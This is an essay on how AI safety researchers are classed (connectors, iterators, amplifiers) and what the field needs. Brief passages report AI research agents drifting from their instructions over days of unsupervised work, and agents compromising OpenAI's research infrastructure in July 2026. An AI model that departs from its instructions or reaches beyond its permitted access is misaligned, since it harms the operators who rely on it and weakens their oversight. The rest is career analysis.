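Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task, which was to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was whether researchers can control a chat model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become unreliable on new data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write a paper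 on each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for a conference.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their opening hypotheses resembled the human authors' hypotheses. They went wrong when experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tabular data dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, then argued that no detector of that kind could work.

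The agents could also get reviews from other AI tools, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the reviews listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both roughly equal weight. They answered serious criticism by adding caveats and claiming less.

Kirgis and colleagues describe this as poor judgment and a lack of creative problem solving, although some of their co-authors prefer other explanations. The agents could carry out an iterator's experiments but could not choose well among them, which by Kidd's distinction makes them engineers rather than iterators. The study did little to test the connector's role, because its human authors supplied the questions and explained why they mattered. It therefore supports the labs' wish for iterators with extreme taste more directly than it supports either the connector or the amplifier forecast.

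The study is small, and its two questions can't represent AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, but it repeated the tabular question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent did find real data of a kind that the earlier one had mostly replaced with synthetic examples.

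The AI Scientist has done better by one measure. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that the system generates its own ideas, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript, and that one of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so its bar was much lower than the one Kirgis's agents missed.

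The two studies of summer 2026 used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results comes from the task and the setup. Chen and colleagues restarted their agents for each attempt, with notes on what they had tried, whereas the agents in the other study ran for days and drifted from their instructions. That probably mattered, but the larger difference seems to be that a score came back after every half hour of training, so the agents could judge whether a direction was worth pursuing. Where no such measure exists, a person still has to make that judgment.

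### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Both experiments left the agents mostly alone, which is not how labs use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes researchers working with agents every day. Before June, OpenAI's research staff worked more total hours than their agents. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. By then, the number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, partly because the company had more computing power.

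OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, but OpenAI measured that share in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and this could understate how much the agents contribute to planning. A plan for a month's research may fit on one page, while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines.

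OpenAI's figures on human intervention are more relevant to the archetypes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. In those tasks, someone noticed that the agent was going wrong and knew what to tell it. That fits the impression of Teichman's interviewees that experienced people get more out of the tools, but OpenAI did not break the interventions down by seniority.

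OpenAI's account also complicates the case for amplifiers, since agents took over some of the work of helping colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels. In the interpretability project described earlier, the amplifier introduced a stuck researcher to a colleague who had already fixed the same bug. An agent that knows the codebase could make that introduction unnecessary, but it might not notice that five people were preparing results that nobody could combine.

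Researchers have 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of their own, so they are also becoming managers of a sort. Kidd advised iterators to learn to manage AI systems as well as people. But if every iterator does this, managing agents becomes part of the iterator's job and doesn't create a separate job for an amplifier. Kidd could then be wrong about which archetype employers will look for, even if he is right about which skills will matter.

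### What would show which forecast is right?

None of this evidence measures hiring. Agents that do an iterator's tasks could reduce the demand for iterators, or they could raise it, because a researcher who gets three times as much done for the same salary is a better bargain. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as others ease. A team that can afford only 60 experiments a week gains little from being able to write code for 120, and needs someone who can pick the best 60. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures work that OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also covers the company's whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure and manage projects, so it can't show what has changed for safety teams.

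Hiring data would need careful interpretation, because hiring can change for reasons other than automation. A nonprofit that grows from 12 people to 25 will look for managers whether or not it uses agents. Employers who are short of supervisors would turn juniors away even if AI wrote no code. OpenAI raised its safety and alignment standards after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, so a burst of safety hiring there might be a response to the incident.

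A fair test of Kidd's forecast would compare organizations of the same size at different times to see whether they employ more managers per researcher or take longer to fill management posts. A sign of rising demand for connectors would be organizations hiring a second person to start a new research agenda while the founder still sets the existing one. Small organizations saw little reason to do this in 2024. The forecast about juniors needs evidence from teams with supervisors to spare. If those teams also stop hiring juniors, automation is a more likely cause than a shortage of supervisors.

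Teams could also look at where their work stalls. Agents sitting idle because they lack a good question to work on would suggest a shortage of connectors. Results that accumulate without anyone reading or combining them would suggest a coordination problem, though more experienced iterators might also clear the backlog. If people read the results promptly but discard most of them because the experiments were badly chosen, the team needs better iterators.

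Researchers could adapt Kirgis and colleagues' method to test this directly, by giving agents the same unpublished question several times with three hours of human help in each run. In one run a connector would help reframe the question, in another an experienced iterator would review the choice of experiments, and in another an amplifier would keep the agent to its schedule and budget. The amplifier might help more than expected, because both main runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or computing would have rescued the papers, so they would presumably expect the connector or the iterator to help more.

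## Does weak employer demand mean the field needs few connectors?

MATS decided to train mostly iterators partly because existing organizations want to hire them but rarely want connectors, while many applicants to MATS and similar programs seem to want to be connectors. It argued that programs should therefore give most of their places to iterators.

Weak employer demand implies that the field needs few connectors only if the field needs whatever its existing employers want to hire. In a comment about interpretability, yams came close to stating this premise, calling job openings and grantmakers' preferences "a decent proxy for the gaps" in the pool of researchers. If the premise is wrong, the advice to the field could be mistaken even if the interviews are entirely accurate.

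MATS's admissions policy depends less on the premise, because MATS fellows will need a salary or a grant. That gives the program a reason to consider job openings even if it thinks employers are wrong about what matters.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that people keep confusing what current researchers say they could use help with and what it would take to make advanced AI safe. MATS replied that "talent needs" meant jobs and grants that could use talent, and that it was describing these openings, not judging which ones should exist. The commenter accepted that the phrase often has this meaning. After another reader called the title misleading, MATS changed it to refer to the needs of AI safety "teams".

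The new title is more accurate, but yams and colleagues went beyond description and judged what the field needs when they concluded that it might be attracting too many inexperienced connectors.

### Asking a company how many chief executives it wants

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum compared asking organizations how many connectors they need to asking companies how many chief executives they want. Nearly every company would say none, because it already has one. Adding up these answers might suggest that nobody should learn to run a company, even though every new company will need someone who can.

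The comparison fits AI safety because most small organizations in the field began with one connector's idea. Teichman attributed the weak demand to this in a reply under the second MATS report, saying that one connector founds the organization and everyone else iterates.

Suppose 20 nonprofits each have a connector in charge and two openings for iterators. A survey would find 40 openings for iterators and none for connectors. If five more connectors each started an organization and hired eight iterators, they would create another 40 jobs, which the survey would have missed because those employers did not exist yet. Most of the openings it did find also exist only because connectors founded the 20 nonprofits.

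yams and colleagues answered that they had "deliberately refrained from commenting much" on what kinds of people the field needs to found new organizations. They said this depended on macrostrategy, the overall plan for how the field should reduce the danger from AI, which they called complicated. That is a reasonable limit for 31 interviews, but they didn't apply it to their conclusion about a surplus of connectors.

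They mentioned founding once, in their advice to MATS, where they wrote that amplifiers are needed to expand existing organizations and found new ones, which creates jobs for connectors and iterators. This is odd, because in their account of small organizations the founder is a connector.

The chief-executive objection shows that the interviews with employers could not measure the need for connectors, but it does not establish that the need is large. Most people who want to run a company would run it badly, and the same may be true of people who want to start a research agenda.

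Funders can judge the field's need for connectors better than employers can, since they pay for work that has no employer yet. Their preference for established directions is probably the best evidence in the 2024 report against training more connectors. But these funders were talking about grants to independent researchers, and they might feel differently about an experienced connector who wanted to build a team.

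### Does the field already have enough ideas?

Employers argue that the field does not lack ideas. Founders told Kidd that they had more ideas than they could use. They were judging their own ideas, but as connectors they would probably value new ideas more than anyone else, so their answer carries some weight.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post from late 2025, Kidd listed agendas that he thought could make good use of many more people. They include AI control, interpretability, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check). He later told a critic that many founders and funders have long lists of things they want someone to build.

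Aspiring connectors without good ideas, the "idea guys" the interviewee complained about, also take up employers' time. Somebody has to read each proposal, find the flaw and explain it, and a small team that does this for every aspiring connector has less time for its own experiments.

Some critics of the field reply that the existing ideas are all bad and that only radically new ones could work. In his conversation with Haimes, Kidd responded by asking, "how will you know it when you see it?" He thought their broad arguments against current agendas could be used to dismiss any agenda. He still saw promise in interpretability and in "alignment MVPs", AI systems just good enough to take over AI safety research.

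The LessWrong commenter who had criticized the 2024 report gave one possible answer in that discussion, which is that a person can know a condition any solution must meet without knowing the solution. For example, the commenter argued that interpretability research that looks inside a model for concepts people already understand would stop working once an AI system formed concepts that were new to humanity. By that standard, people could recognize a proposal for reading unfamiliar concepts as the kind of new idea the critics want, even before anyone knew whether it worked.

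Another participant doubted that anyone can identify such conditions in advance. They wrote that people who plan a climb from far away may be wrong about which part will be hard. They expected the most useful research to come from trying something extremely simple, getting a strange result and following it up.

Much of the disagreement about connectors is over whether careful argument can show in advance what a solution must do, or whether surprises in the laboratory are a better guide. In the first case, the field needs more people who argue well and can turn their arguments into experiments, and in the second it needs more iterators, some of whom will find new agendas by accident. Interpretability gives some support to each view, since researchers have made progress there mostly by experiment, but the commenter's objection is about systems that do not exist yet.

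### What if the agendas are wrong?

Haimes compared training iterators to training paralegals instead of lawyers, and asked whether the field was investing too much in iterators before it had enough people to start lines of research, since a new field has a lot of ground to cover. Kidd defended iterators as people with judgment of their own. But better iterators would not solve the problem Haimes raised, because even an excellent iterator makes progress on an agenda that somebody else began.

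Kidd replied that MATS is right to produce iterators if the people running organizations are right that they have plenty of good ideas.

A simplified case shows what the field could lose if they are wrong. Suppose a field has five agendas that all depend on one assumption about how advanced AI will work, and the assumption has a 50% chance of being true. One of the five will succeed if the assumption is true, and all five will fail if it is false. Doubling the number of iterators may bring success sooner, but it can't raise the chance of success above 50%. Suppose a connector then starts a sixth agenda that has a 10% chance of working whether or not the assumption is true. This raises the field's chance of success to 55%, because the sixth agenda succeeds in a tenth of the cases where the other five fail.

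If the agendas overlapped less, the sixth agenda would matter less. If time is short, getting results sooner may also be worth more than five percentage points. The value of another connector therefore depends on how much the current agendas have in common, which a survey of vacancies does not measure.

MATS makes some effort to diversify the research it supports. According to Kidd, 275 people applied to be mentors in one summer program, and about 30 expert advisers reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%. It chose among the rest itself, using past ratings and trying to cover a range of topics, including some long shots. Kidd modeled the panel on the experts whom Coefficient Giving (the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy) consulted or would consult. An agenda that such experts dislike can therefore get in only through one of the discretionary places,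 and may also struggle to get funding elsewhere.

In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claimed that MATS had dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. He said that MATS had drawn on experts in the mentors' field and feedback from past fellows in making the decision. The critic, who did not know the details, called the original comment a bit cruel and praised MATS as the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered. But they maintained that most of the field has the wrong priorities, and that MATS should judge for itself rather than defer to committees.

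Another commenter described how recruiting can backfire. Between 2018 and 2020, this person helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, recruit at workshops. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left wanting to work on it. A few months later, the participant took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The commenter guessed that the workshops did more good than harm overall. Still, a program that trains many people has a large effect in whichever direction they go, and iterators rely more than connectors on others to choose a good direction.

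Although employers preferred iterators, MATS wrote in its report on the late-2025 interviews that for the field as a whole, producing people who set research agendas "may hold higher expected value" than producing more people to work on existing ones. Expected value is the size of a payoff multiplied by its probability, so this can be true even if most aspiring connectors never start a successful agenda. Suppose one in 20 does, and that agenda gives 40 people useful work. Training all 20 then creates useful work for an average of two people per trainee, not counting what the other 19 do.

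MATS gave no such figures and did not say whether the judgment came from interviewees or its own staff. It also did not base the point on automation, which many interviewees expected to make connectors more valuable. The sentence matters mainly because it distinguishes what employers want from what the field needs. MATS had treated the two as nearly the same when it wrote about connectors in 2024.

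### Are founders connectors?

*AI safety undervalues founders* mostly argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organizations or train others. Kidd thought this drives away potential founders and amplifiers. He described the post as "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like, and disclosed a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself.

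He argued mainly from growth rates, writing that applications to MATS were rising much faster than "deployed research talent", which was growing by 25% a year. Applications from mentors grow by a factor of 1.5 a year in the LessWrong version of *AI safety undervalues founders*, but by a factor of 2.2 in the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. In both versions he gives 25% for deployed talent and considers making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growth of 25% a year would make it only about six times larger in that period. A tenfold increase needs about 33% a year and a hundredfold increase about 78%.

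Kidd concluded that training programs and founders are the main limits on growth. One critic replied that anyone who just wants the field to grow could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can absorb a lot of people. Kidd did not think a great founder would do more for the field's growth at one of those organizations than by starting something new.

Technical employers told Teichman that they lacked supervisors, though, and a new organization does not automatically add any. If a senior researcher leaves a lab to found a nonprofit, the lab loses a supervisor. The field gains capacity if that researcher was underused, as in the larger organizations whose headcount rules prevented hiring, or if the founder comes from outside the field. Otherwise the founder may mostly be moving existing jobs.

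Another commenter argued that people who think about hiring especially undervalue founders. An ordinary recruit is worth the difference between that person and the next-best candidate, while a founder's value depends on whether the organization and all its jobs would exist without them. This strengthens the chief-executive objection, but it applies to founders of any archetype.

Not all the founders Kidd named fit the connector type. Shlegeris does, but the 2024 report classed Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, as an iterator. Kidd also named MATS and BlueDot as successful organizations, which train people rather than pursue a research agenda. In his view, strong researchers should found research organizations, but field-building organizations, advocacy groups and product companies often don't need a founder with research skills. An amplifier could lead many of these.

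Neel Nanda was more cautious. He thought founders in AI safety should usually have experience in the field first, because they constantly have to make hard decisions without a mentor and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He could hardly think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that Nanda had written relatively few papers when MATS first approached him about mentoring, and had since become one of the most influential mentors in the field.

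Nanda is one good bet among many that Kidd has made, and mentoring a few fellows inside an established program is easier than running an organization. But both men were happy with a likely solution, which is for someone with organizational skills to team up with an expert. That pairing could be an amplifier and a connector. If so, employers' vacancies understate the need for amplifiers too, because co-founders don't apply for jobs.

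#### New agendas and copies of old ones

Some critics doubted that Kidd's plan would produce the kind of founder the field needs. One argued that the reason to found something is that everyone else is neglecting a problem. Founders should not expect to learn about such a problem from incubators, investors or feedback on a pitch, since these reflect what people already believe. On this view, a fifth company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities adds little.

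Kidd disagreed. He counted only three or four decent-sized organizations doing such tests, and thought newcomers could specialize, for example in biological weapons or AI's ability to manipulate people.

Both kinds of founder can be useful, but only the critic's kind has to be a connector. A fifth testing company needs a competent iterator who knows the methods and an amplifier who can build a team. Calling for more founders is therefore not the same as calling for more connectors.

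A commenter made a related distinction between people who want to lead an army of researchers and "reluctant founders", who see work that needs doing and build a team because they cannot do it alone. The commenter was skeptical of the first group. An ordinary startup fails if nobody buys its product, but a safety nonprofit depends on funders, the big AI companies and its reputation in the San Francisco Bay Area. If the people whose opinions it depends on are wrong about which research matters, a misdirected organization can last for years.

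### What could a program do for connectors?

MATS still admits connectors. Replying to a critic of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that the share of fellows with a strong connector disposition seemed to have fallen over time, but that their number had generally risen as the program grew. He credited MATS's effort to choose mentors from a range of research areas. He was giving his impressions and included no counts.

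Other forms of support have drawbacks. The LessWrong commenter wanted funders to pay promising newcomers for up to three years, with little evaluation, to think about the hardest problems from scratch. Kidd doubted that money would be enough without mentors, useful feedback and other researchers to talk to. He suggested that doctoral programs offer time and independence, though another commenter thought the pressure to publish would push students toward safer topics. Kidd also offered to consider funding a revival of Refine, a program meant to help people develop new research agendas. Participants in the discussion thought the original had been far too short for that.

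A former fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts recalled that the fourth had more "very incompetent people" but also a few extremely impressive ones, who were rarer in the eighth. One person's memory of two groups is weak evidence, and MATS reports that mentors' ratings and coding scores have risen. But one would expect this pattern if selection had moved toward iterators, who are useful early and fairly predictable, and away from connectors, whom yams and colleagues described as high-variance. A program that wants to produce the next founder of an agenda may have to admit several people who seem like poor choices for a year or two.

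## Do real researchers and real jobs fit three archetypes?

MATS gives most of its places to iterators, which assumes that its staff can tell an iterator from a connector. yams and colleagues wrote that the archetypes "aren't as strict as, say, Diablo classes", the character types that players of that video game choose at the start and keep. They also thought that abilities tend to converge with experience, which often makes experienced researchers impossible to classify neatly. They left many influential researchers out of their examples because those people's careers did not obviously fit one type.

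That was reasonable for a list of illustrations, but it means the list can't show how well the scheme fits the field. One test would be to have two people separately sort the same 100 researchers and count how often they agree. MATS did not report doing this.

Convergence can make connectors hard to identify at any stage. MATS says people often recognize a connector only once that person is contributing to the field. Early on there is little evidence, and if abilities have converged by the time people are contributing, experienced researchers resemble each other. The archetypes also fit inexperienced people best, while the technical employers Teichman studied mostly wanted experienced ones.

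Career stage may explain part of the difference between connectors and iterators. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, a paper on how academics choose what to study, proposes that scientists gain more say over which problems they work on as they advance. A doctoral student may work on a problem chosen by a supervisor and, twenty years later, choose problems for others. That person could look like an iterator at 25 and a connector at 45 without any change in talent. This fits MATS's view that experienced iterators often do well in jobs suited to connectors. Not everyone follows this path, since some aspiring connectors spend their first years reading and arguing instead of working on an assigned problem.

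### What did earlier schemes record that MATS dropped?

Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* advises anyone who can set good, novel research agendas to do so, and gives Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as examples of people who did. MATS classified Christiano as a connector and Olah as an iterator.

Both choices make sense. Rogers-Smith grouped people by their responsibilities, and Christiano and Olah both set agendas. yams and colleagues grouped people by where their ideas come from, which is theory for Christiano and experiments for Olah. But MATS later described connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, and there is a strong case that Olah does. Rogers-Smith's grouping is more useful to an employer who wants somebody to start an agenda.

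#### Leads and contributors

Rohin Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, had already divided researchers into "leads", who set agendas, and "helpers", who carry out the projects leads propose. Rogers-Smith copied nearly all of his categories from Shah and called the helpers "contributors". A lead adds value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and a contributor mainly by finishing projects quickly. Rogers-Smith concedes that nobody can fully separate these activities, since a contributor still has to decide how to proceed when an experiment fails.

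Unlike the archetypes, this division accounts for rank. If MATS had interviewed employers using Shah's terms, the shortage of senior people might have been clearer in 2024, though not fully clear, because someone who chooses excellent projects can be a poor supervisor.

Rogers-Smith also separated theoretical from empirical work. A theoretical lead mostly thinks and writes, programs little, and may produce a theorem. In May 2022, he knew of theoretical contributor jobs only at ARC, the Alignment Research Center. The 2024 report's only archetype for people who work from theory is the connector, who links theory to experiments. A mathematician who proves theorems about idealized agents therefore has no obvious place among the three archetypes.

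Rogers-Smith's guide also rates how much of each skill a job needs. An empirical lead needs strong research taste and moderate programming ability, and an empirical contributor needs the reverse. Someone strong in both skills could therefore do either job.

#### Theorists, experimentalists and distillitators

At least one part of MATS used a different scheme before the archetypes. In *MATS Models*, John Wentworth described dividing his summer 2022 fellows into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a blend of "distiller" and "facilitator". He thought it was hard to find people with even two of the relevant skills, so he put people with different skills together. Working together would help them use experiments to rule out bad theories and theory to choose which experiments to run.

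The distillitator's job was to help the theorist put an idea into a form that others could use. The distillitator asked for concrete examples, repeated the argument back, and avoided adding ideas of their own, which could easily replace the theorist's vague intuition by accident. Afterwards, they wrote up the team's work.

Under the MATS archetypes, this person would be some kind of amplifier, but a good distillitator need not be able to run a project or manage anyone. The difference affects the advice for connectors. yams and colleagues warned that connectors who cling to theories without making them understandable face repeated rejection, and suggested that they work on their social skills. Another solution, as in Wentworth's teams, is to give the connector a colleague who makes the theory understandable. An organization that thinks only in terms of the three archetypes might never advertise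 that job.

Wentworth encouraged everyone to do work outside their own role, though the person whose role covered a task had to make sure that someone did it. A role in this sense is a responsibility within a team, so it doesn't require a matching type of person.

He did agree with the later report about recruiting. He found theorists the hardest to recognize and experimentalists the easiest to recruit, because a CV full of machine learning work is decent evidence. His agreement is only partly independent support, since he was choosing people within the same program.

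#### Other schemes

yams and colleagues also acknowledged two pairs of labels, Vanessa Kosoy's "prosers" and "poets" and Adam Shimi's "mosaics" and "palimpsests". Shimi's terms apply more naturally to bodies of research than to people. A mosaic grows as people add tiles, while a palimpsest is a page on which someone has written over an older text. Iterators can add tiles to an established agenda for years. If each advance in a field rewrites the last one, small additions don't last, and the field may need more people who rethink the whole. The archetypes describe researchers without saying which kind of field they would join.

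Other organizations that advise newcomers seem to have borrowed their schemes. BlueDot Impact published an audio version of Rogers-Smith's guide, with minor updates by Adam Jones. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* distinguishes empirical contributors, research leads and theoretical researchers, and credits Rogers-Smith for his help and his article. Someone who prepares with these materials and then applies to MATS will encounter two sets of terms, in which "contributor" corresponds only roughly to "iterator".

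### Are research engineers iterators?

The Anthropic commenter who wanted research engineers to count for more cited *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper from the company's interpretability team. The commenter pointed to its credits for infrastructure, tooling and core algorithms as examples of engineers' work.

yams, who classed research engineers as iterators, thought that someone with a background in software could prepare for the job by running experiments that require building a lot of their own tools. yams guessed that MATS fellows who worked on model evaluations, demonstrations of dangerous behavior, scalable oversight or AI control could become strong research engineers, and that timed coding tests would help find them.

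The reply works for engineers who run experiments, but less well for those who make experiments possible. Suppose a team has a method that finds interpretable features in a small model and wants to try it on a model 100 times larger. The data no longer fits on one machine, so an engineer spends four months splitting the work across many machines and finding out why the job crashes every few hours. The engineer tests no hypothesis about language models in that time, and so looks unproductive by the usual standard for an iterator, which is how much a person learns per week. But the team's iterators can't study the larger model until the work is done.

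The engineer's effect is closer to an amplifier's, because it comes through other people's research. But the engineer helps by writing code, and may have no interest in managing anyone.

Shah and Rogers-Smith treated software engineering as a separate path. Their examples were building frameworks for networks too large for one graphics processor and reorganizing code so that colleagues can run experiments faster. The guide quotes someone at Anthropic who considered long experience of writing code the hard part and thought the company could easily teach machine learning. Such an employer could hire an engineer with no research record. A training program told that "labs want iterators" will probably look for people who have run many experiments, and so miss this engineer and many others suited to labs' implementation jobs.

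Some evidence supports yams's view. The 2022 guide reported that the line between researchers and engineers was dissolving at Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because their research depended more on scaling up systems than on finding novel directions. Where one person does both jobs, it matters little which label MATS uses. But the 2024 report ranks iterators above machine learning engineers for small organizations, which makes sense only if the two are different.

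Universities have a similar problem with tool specialists. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, a case study of a UK university, describes some researchers with deep and unusual knowledge of one instrument or model. They publish, supervise students and sometimes lead funding proposals, but they cannot officially head a project because many funders require the head to have a permanent job. Funders' categories make them look junior, even though their groups could hardly replace them.

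### Which other jobs fall outside the scheme?

Gray, commenting on Rogers-Smith's guide, said it left out social scientists and experts in human data. Social scientists can help with questions such as what counts as acceptable evidence that an AI system is honest, or whether a response is harmful. Human data experts recruit, train and manage the people who label examples or judge a model's answers, which Gray described as difficult and complex work. The same objection applies to the archetypes. MATS interviewed social scientists for its 2024 report but gave them no clear place in its scheme.

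In an article for people changing careers, 80,000 Hours argued more broadly that a group of researchers will get a lot of research done but may change nothing without other kinds of workers. Somebody has to get reports to the right readers and make sure everyone gets paid. It also said that insiders had written most AI safety material for other insiders, which leaves a gap for people who can explain the subject to policymakers, journalists and the public.

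Some of these jobs fit the archetypes better than others:

| Job | Nearest archetype | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher on an established agenda | Iterator | Good |
| Manager of a research team | Amplifier | Good |
| Engineer who builds training infrastructure | Iterator | Loose: may run no experiments of their own |
| Manager of data labelers | Amplifier | Loose: needs expertise in human judgment more than in models |
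| Writer who explains AI risk to the public | Amplifier | Poor: needs no ability to do research |
| Social scientist who studies how people judge AI | Iterator, if the work is experimental | Loose: trained in different methods |
| Information security expert | None | Protects research without doing or managing it |

Most of these gaps aren't the fault of yams and colleagues, who designed the archetypes to describe strengths in technical research. But when people use the scheme more widely, "amplifier" comes to mean anyone who is useful but doesn't do research, so an employer who asks for one says very little about who they need. MATS's later report already stretched the word to cover people who turn technical ideas into government action.

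A description of someone's qualities applies to a wider range of jobs than an archetype does. An 80,000 Hours manager who had moved from technical support into an AI-related job had a colleague there who used to be a critical care nurse. The article's explanation was that a great critical care nurse must be organized and good at solving problems. Few nurses would meet the 2024 definition of an amplifier, but an employer could see from those qualities why one might do well.

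### Are people with vision worse at compromise?

Several employers in the 2024 interviews thought that people with more research vision tended to be less willing to compromise. This pattern could appear among their candidates even if the two qualities were unrelated in the wider population.

Suppose 1,000 people are interested in working in AI safety. Half have strong research vision and half are good at compromise, and having one quality doesn't affect the chance of having the other. Then 250 people have both, 250 have only vision, 250 are good only at compromise, and 250 have neither. Employers interview everyone except the last group. Half of the 500 people with vision they meet are good at compromise. All 250 of the other candidates are, because they would not have got an interview otherwise. An employer who met all 750 would measure a correlation of −0.5 between vision and compromise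 and conclude that the two conflict.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Here the way employers choose whom to meet creates the whole pattern.

A different filter would make it stronger. People with both qualities are the most likely to have already founded an organization or taken a senior job, so they rarely apply for management jobs elsewhere. If 200 of the 250 are unavailable, only 50 of the 300 visionaries the employer meets, or one in six, are good at compromise.

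Two skills can also seem to conflict just because both are rare. If one person in ten has great research taste and one in ten is a great manager, and the two skills are unrelated, only one in 100 has both. An employer could interview dozens of people without finding one, and might reasonably wonder whether such people exist.

None of this shows that the interviewees were wrong. Stubbornness may help a researcher stick with an unpopular idea for years, and it would also make compromise harder. The cause hardly matters to an employer with a post to fill, because the available candidates with vision are less likely to compromise either way.

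The cause matters more to a training program deciding whether to teach connectors to compromise. If selection produced the pattern, this training should not make them worse researchers. If the qualities conflict, the training might make some of them give up good ideas too soon. To find out, someone would have to rate both qualities in a group chosen for neither, such as all the first-year doctoral students in a department. MATS fellows would not be a suitable group, because MATS has already selected them.

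Selection could also explain yams and colleagues' other suspicion, that people familiar with AI safety culture tend to have weaker soft skills. If people can enter the field either by knowing its culture well or by being unusually good with people, those in it who lack one strength will tend to have the other.

### What types of scientist appear in publication records?

MATS built its archetypes from interviews. In *Task specialization across research careers* (2020), Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues instead looked for types of researcher in the statements some journals print about what each author contributed to a paper. They collected these statements for 70,694 papers in medicine and the life sciences, with 347,136 authors, from PLoS journals. The statements recorded whether an author conceived and designed the experiments, performed them, analyzed the data, contributed materials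 or tools, or wrote the paper.

To follow whole careers, the team also needed to include papers without such statements. It trained a statistical model to predict each author's contributions from facts such as their position in the author list, the number of co-authors and the years since their first paper. On PLoS papers not used for training, the model's predictions were wrong about 6 to 8% of the time. The team then applied the model to 6.2 million papers by 222,925 scientists and worked out each scientist's typical contributions at four career stages.

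The team then used archetypal analysis, which finds the most extreme profiles in a dataset and describes everyone else as a mixture of them. A scientist might be 60% one archetype, 30% another and 10% a third. The team assigned each scientist to the archetype with the largest share.

Three archetypes emerged among scientists who had published their first paper between 5 and 30 years earlier:

- **Leaders** conceive experiments and write papers, and seldom perform the experiments.
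- **Specialized** scientists perform experiments and analyze data.
- **Supporting** scientists score low on nearly every contribution.

Leaders somewhat resemble connectors or research leads, and specialized scientists somewhat resemble iterators. The mixtures are a precise version of MATS's caveat that few people fit one type. The number of archetypes also depends on career stage. No leaders appeared among scientists in their first five years, and no specialized type appeared among those with 30 years or more. Yet 98% of the scientists who reached that last stage had been specialized at the start, so the same person can evidently belong to different types at different times.

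Amplifiers do not appear, but the data could not have revealed them because the contribution statements had no category for managing people or keeping a project on schedule. The supporting scientists are defined by small contributions to the paper, not by skill with people, so they are not amplifiers.

The supporting type is useful, though, because it lets a mixture show that a scientist contributes little of anything. MATS's scheme has no such type, so describing a fellow as 70% iterator and 30% connector gives the balance of their strengths but not how strong they are.

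#### How far can the comparison go?

Archetypal analysis is weak evidence that scientists come in types, because it looks for extremes and will find some even if people are spread evenly between them, much as a map has a northernmost town whether or not its towns form clusters. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues chose the number of archetypes by checking when adding another stopped improving the fit by much. This gives a compact description of the data but doesn't show that scientists fall into three separate groups.

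The predictions may also overstate the role of career stage. Years since first publication was one of the inputs, so the model would probably predict a typical professor's profile even for one who still performs every experiment. Biomedical research, with its laboratories and long author lists, is also organized differently from AI safety, where a senior researcher can run an experiment from a laptop.

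Still, two of the findings should make MATS cautious about judging people by their record. One concerns MATS's rule for comparing postdocs by number of papers. In the biomedical data, specialized scientists in early and middle career, the closest match to iterators, published much less than leaders or supporting scientists. Counting papers would therefore tend to favor people who design studies and write them up over those who do the experiments. MATS's rule reduces this problem by comparing papers of similar quality within one field, but a paper count can't show which author did the work.

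Among early-career scientists, men were also more likely to be leaders (43%, compared with 27% of women). Robinson-Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research in which women did a disproportionate share of technical work even after allowing for career age. A person's past work partly reflects the tasks that supervisors gave them. If MATS infers an applicant's archetype from their CV, it may label them an iterator when they never got a chance to choose the question.

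Specialized scientists also tended to have shorter careers than leaders, though longer than supporting scientists. About 84% of early-career leaders went on to the next stage, compared with 30% of specialized scientists and 16% of supporting ones. The sample includes people who began publishing too recently to have reached later stages, so these figures overstate how many left. But the gap between leaders and the other two groups is large, and Robinson-Garcia and colleagues suspect that universities reward publishing and leading more than good technical work. If that is also true of computer science, universities may undervalue some of the iterators AI safety employers want.

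### How much does a label lose?

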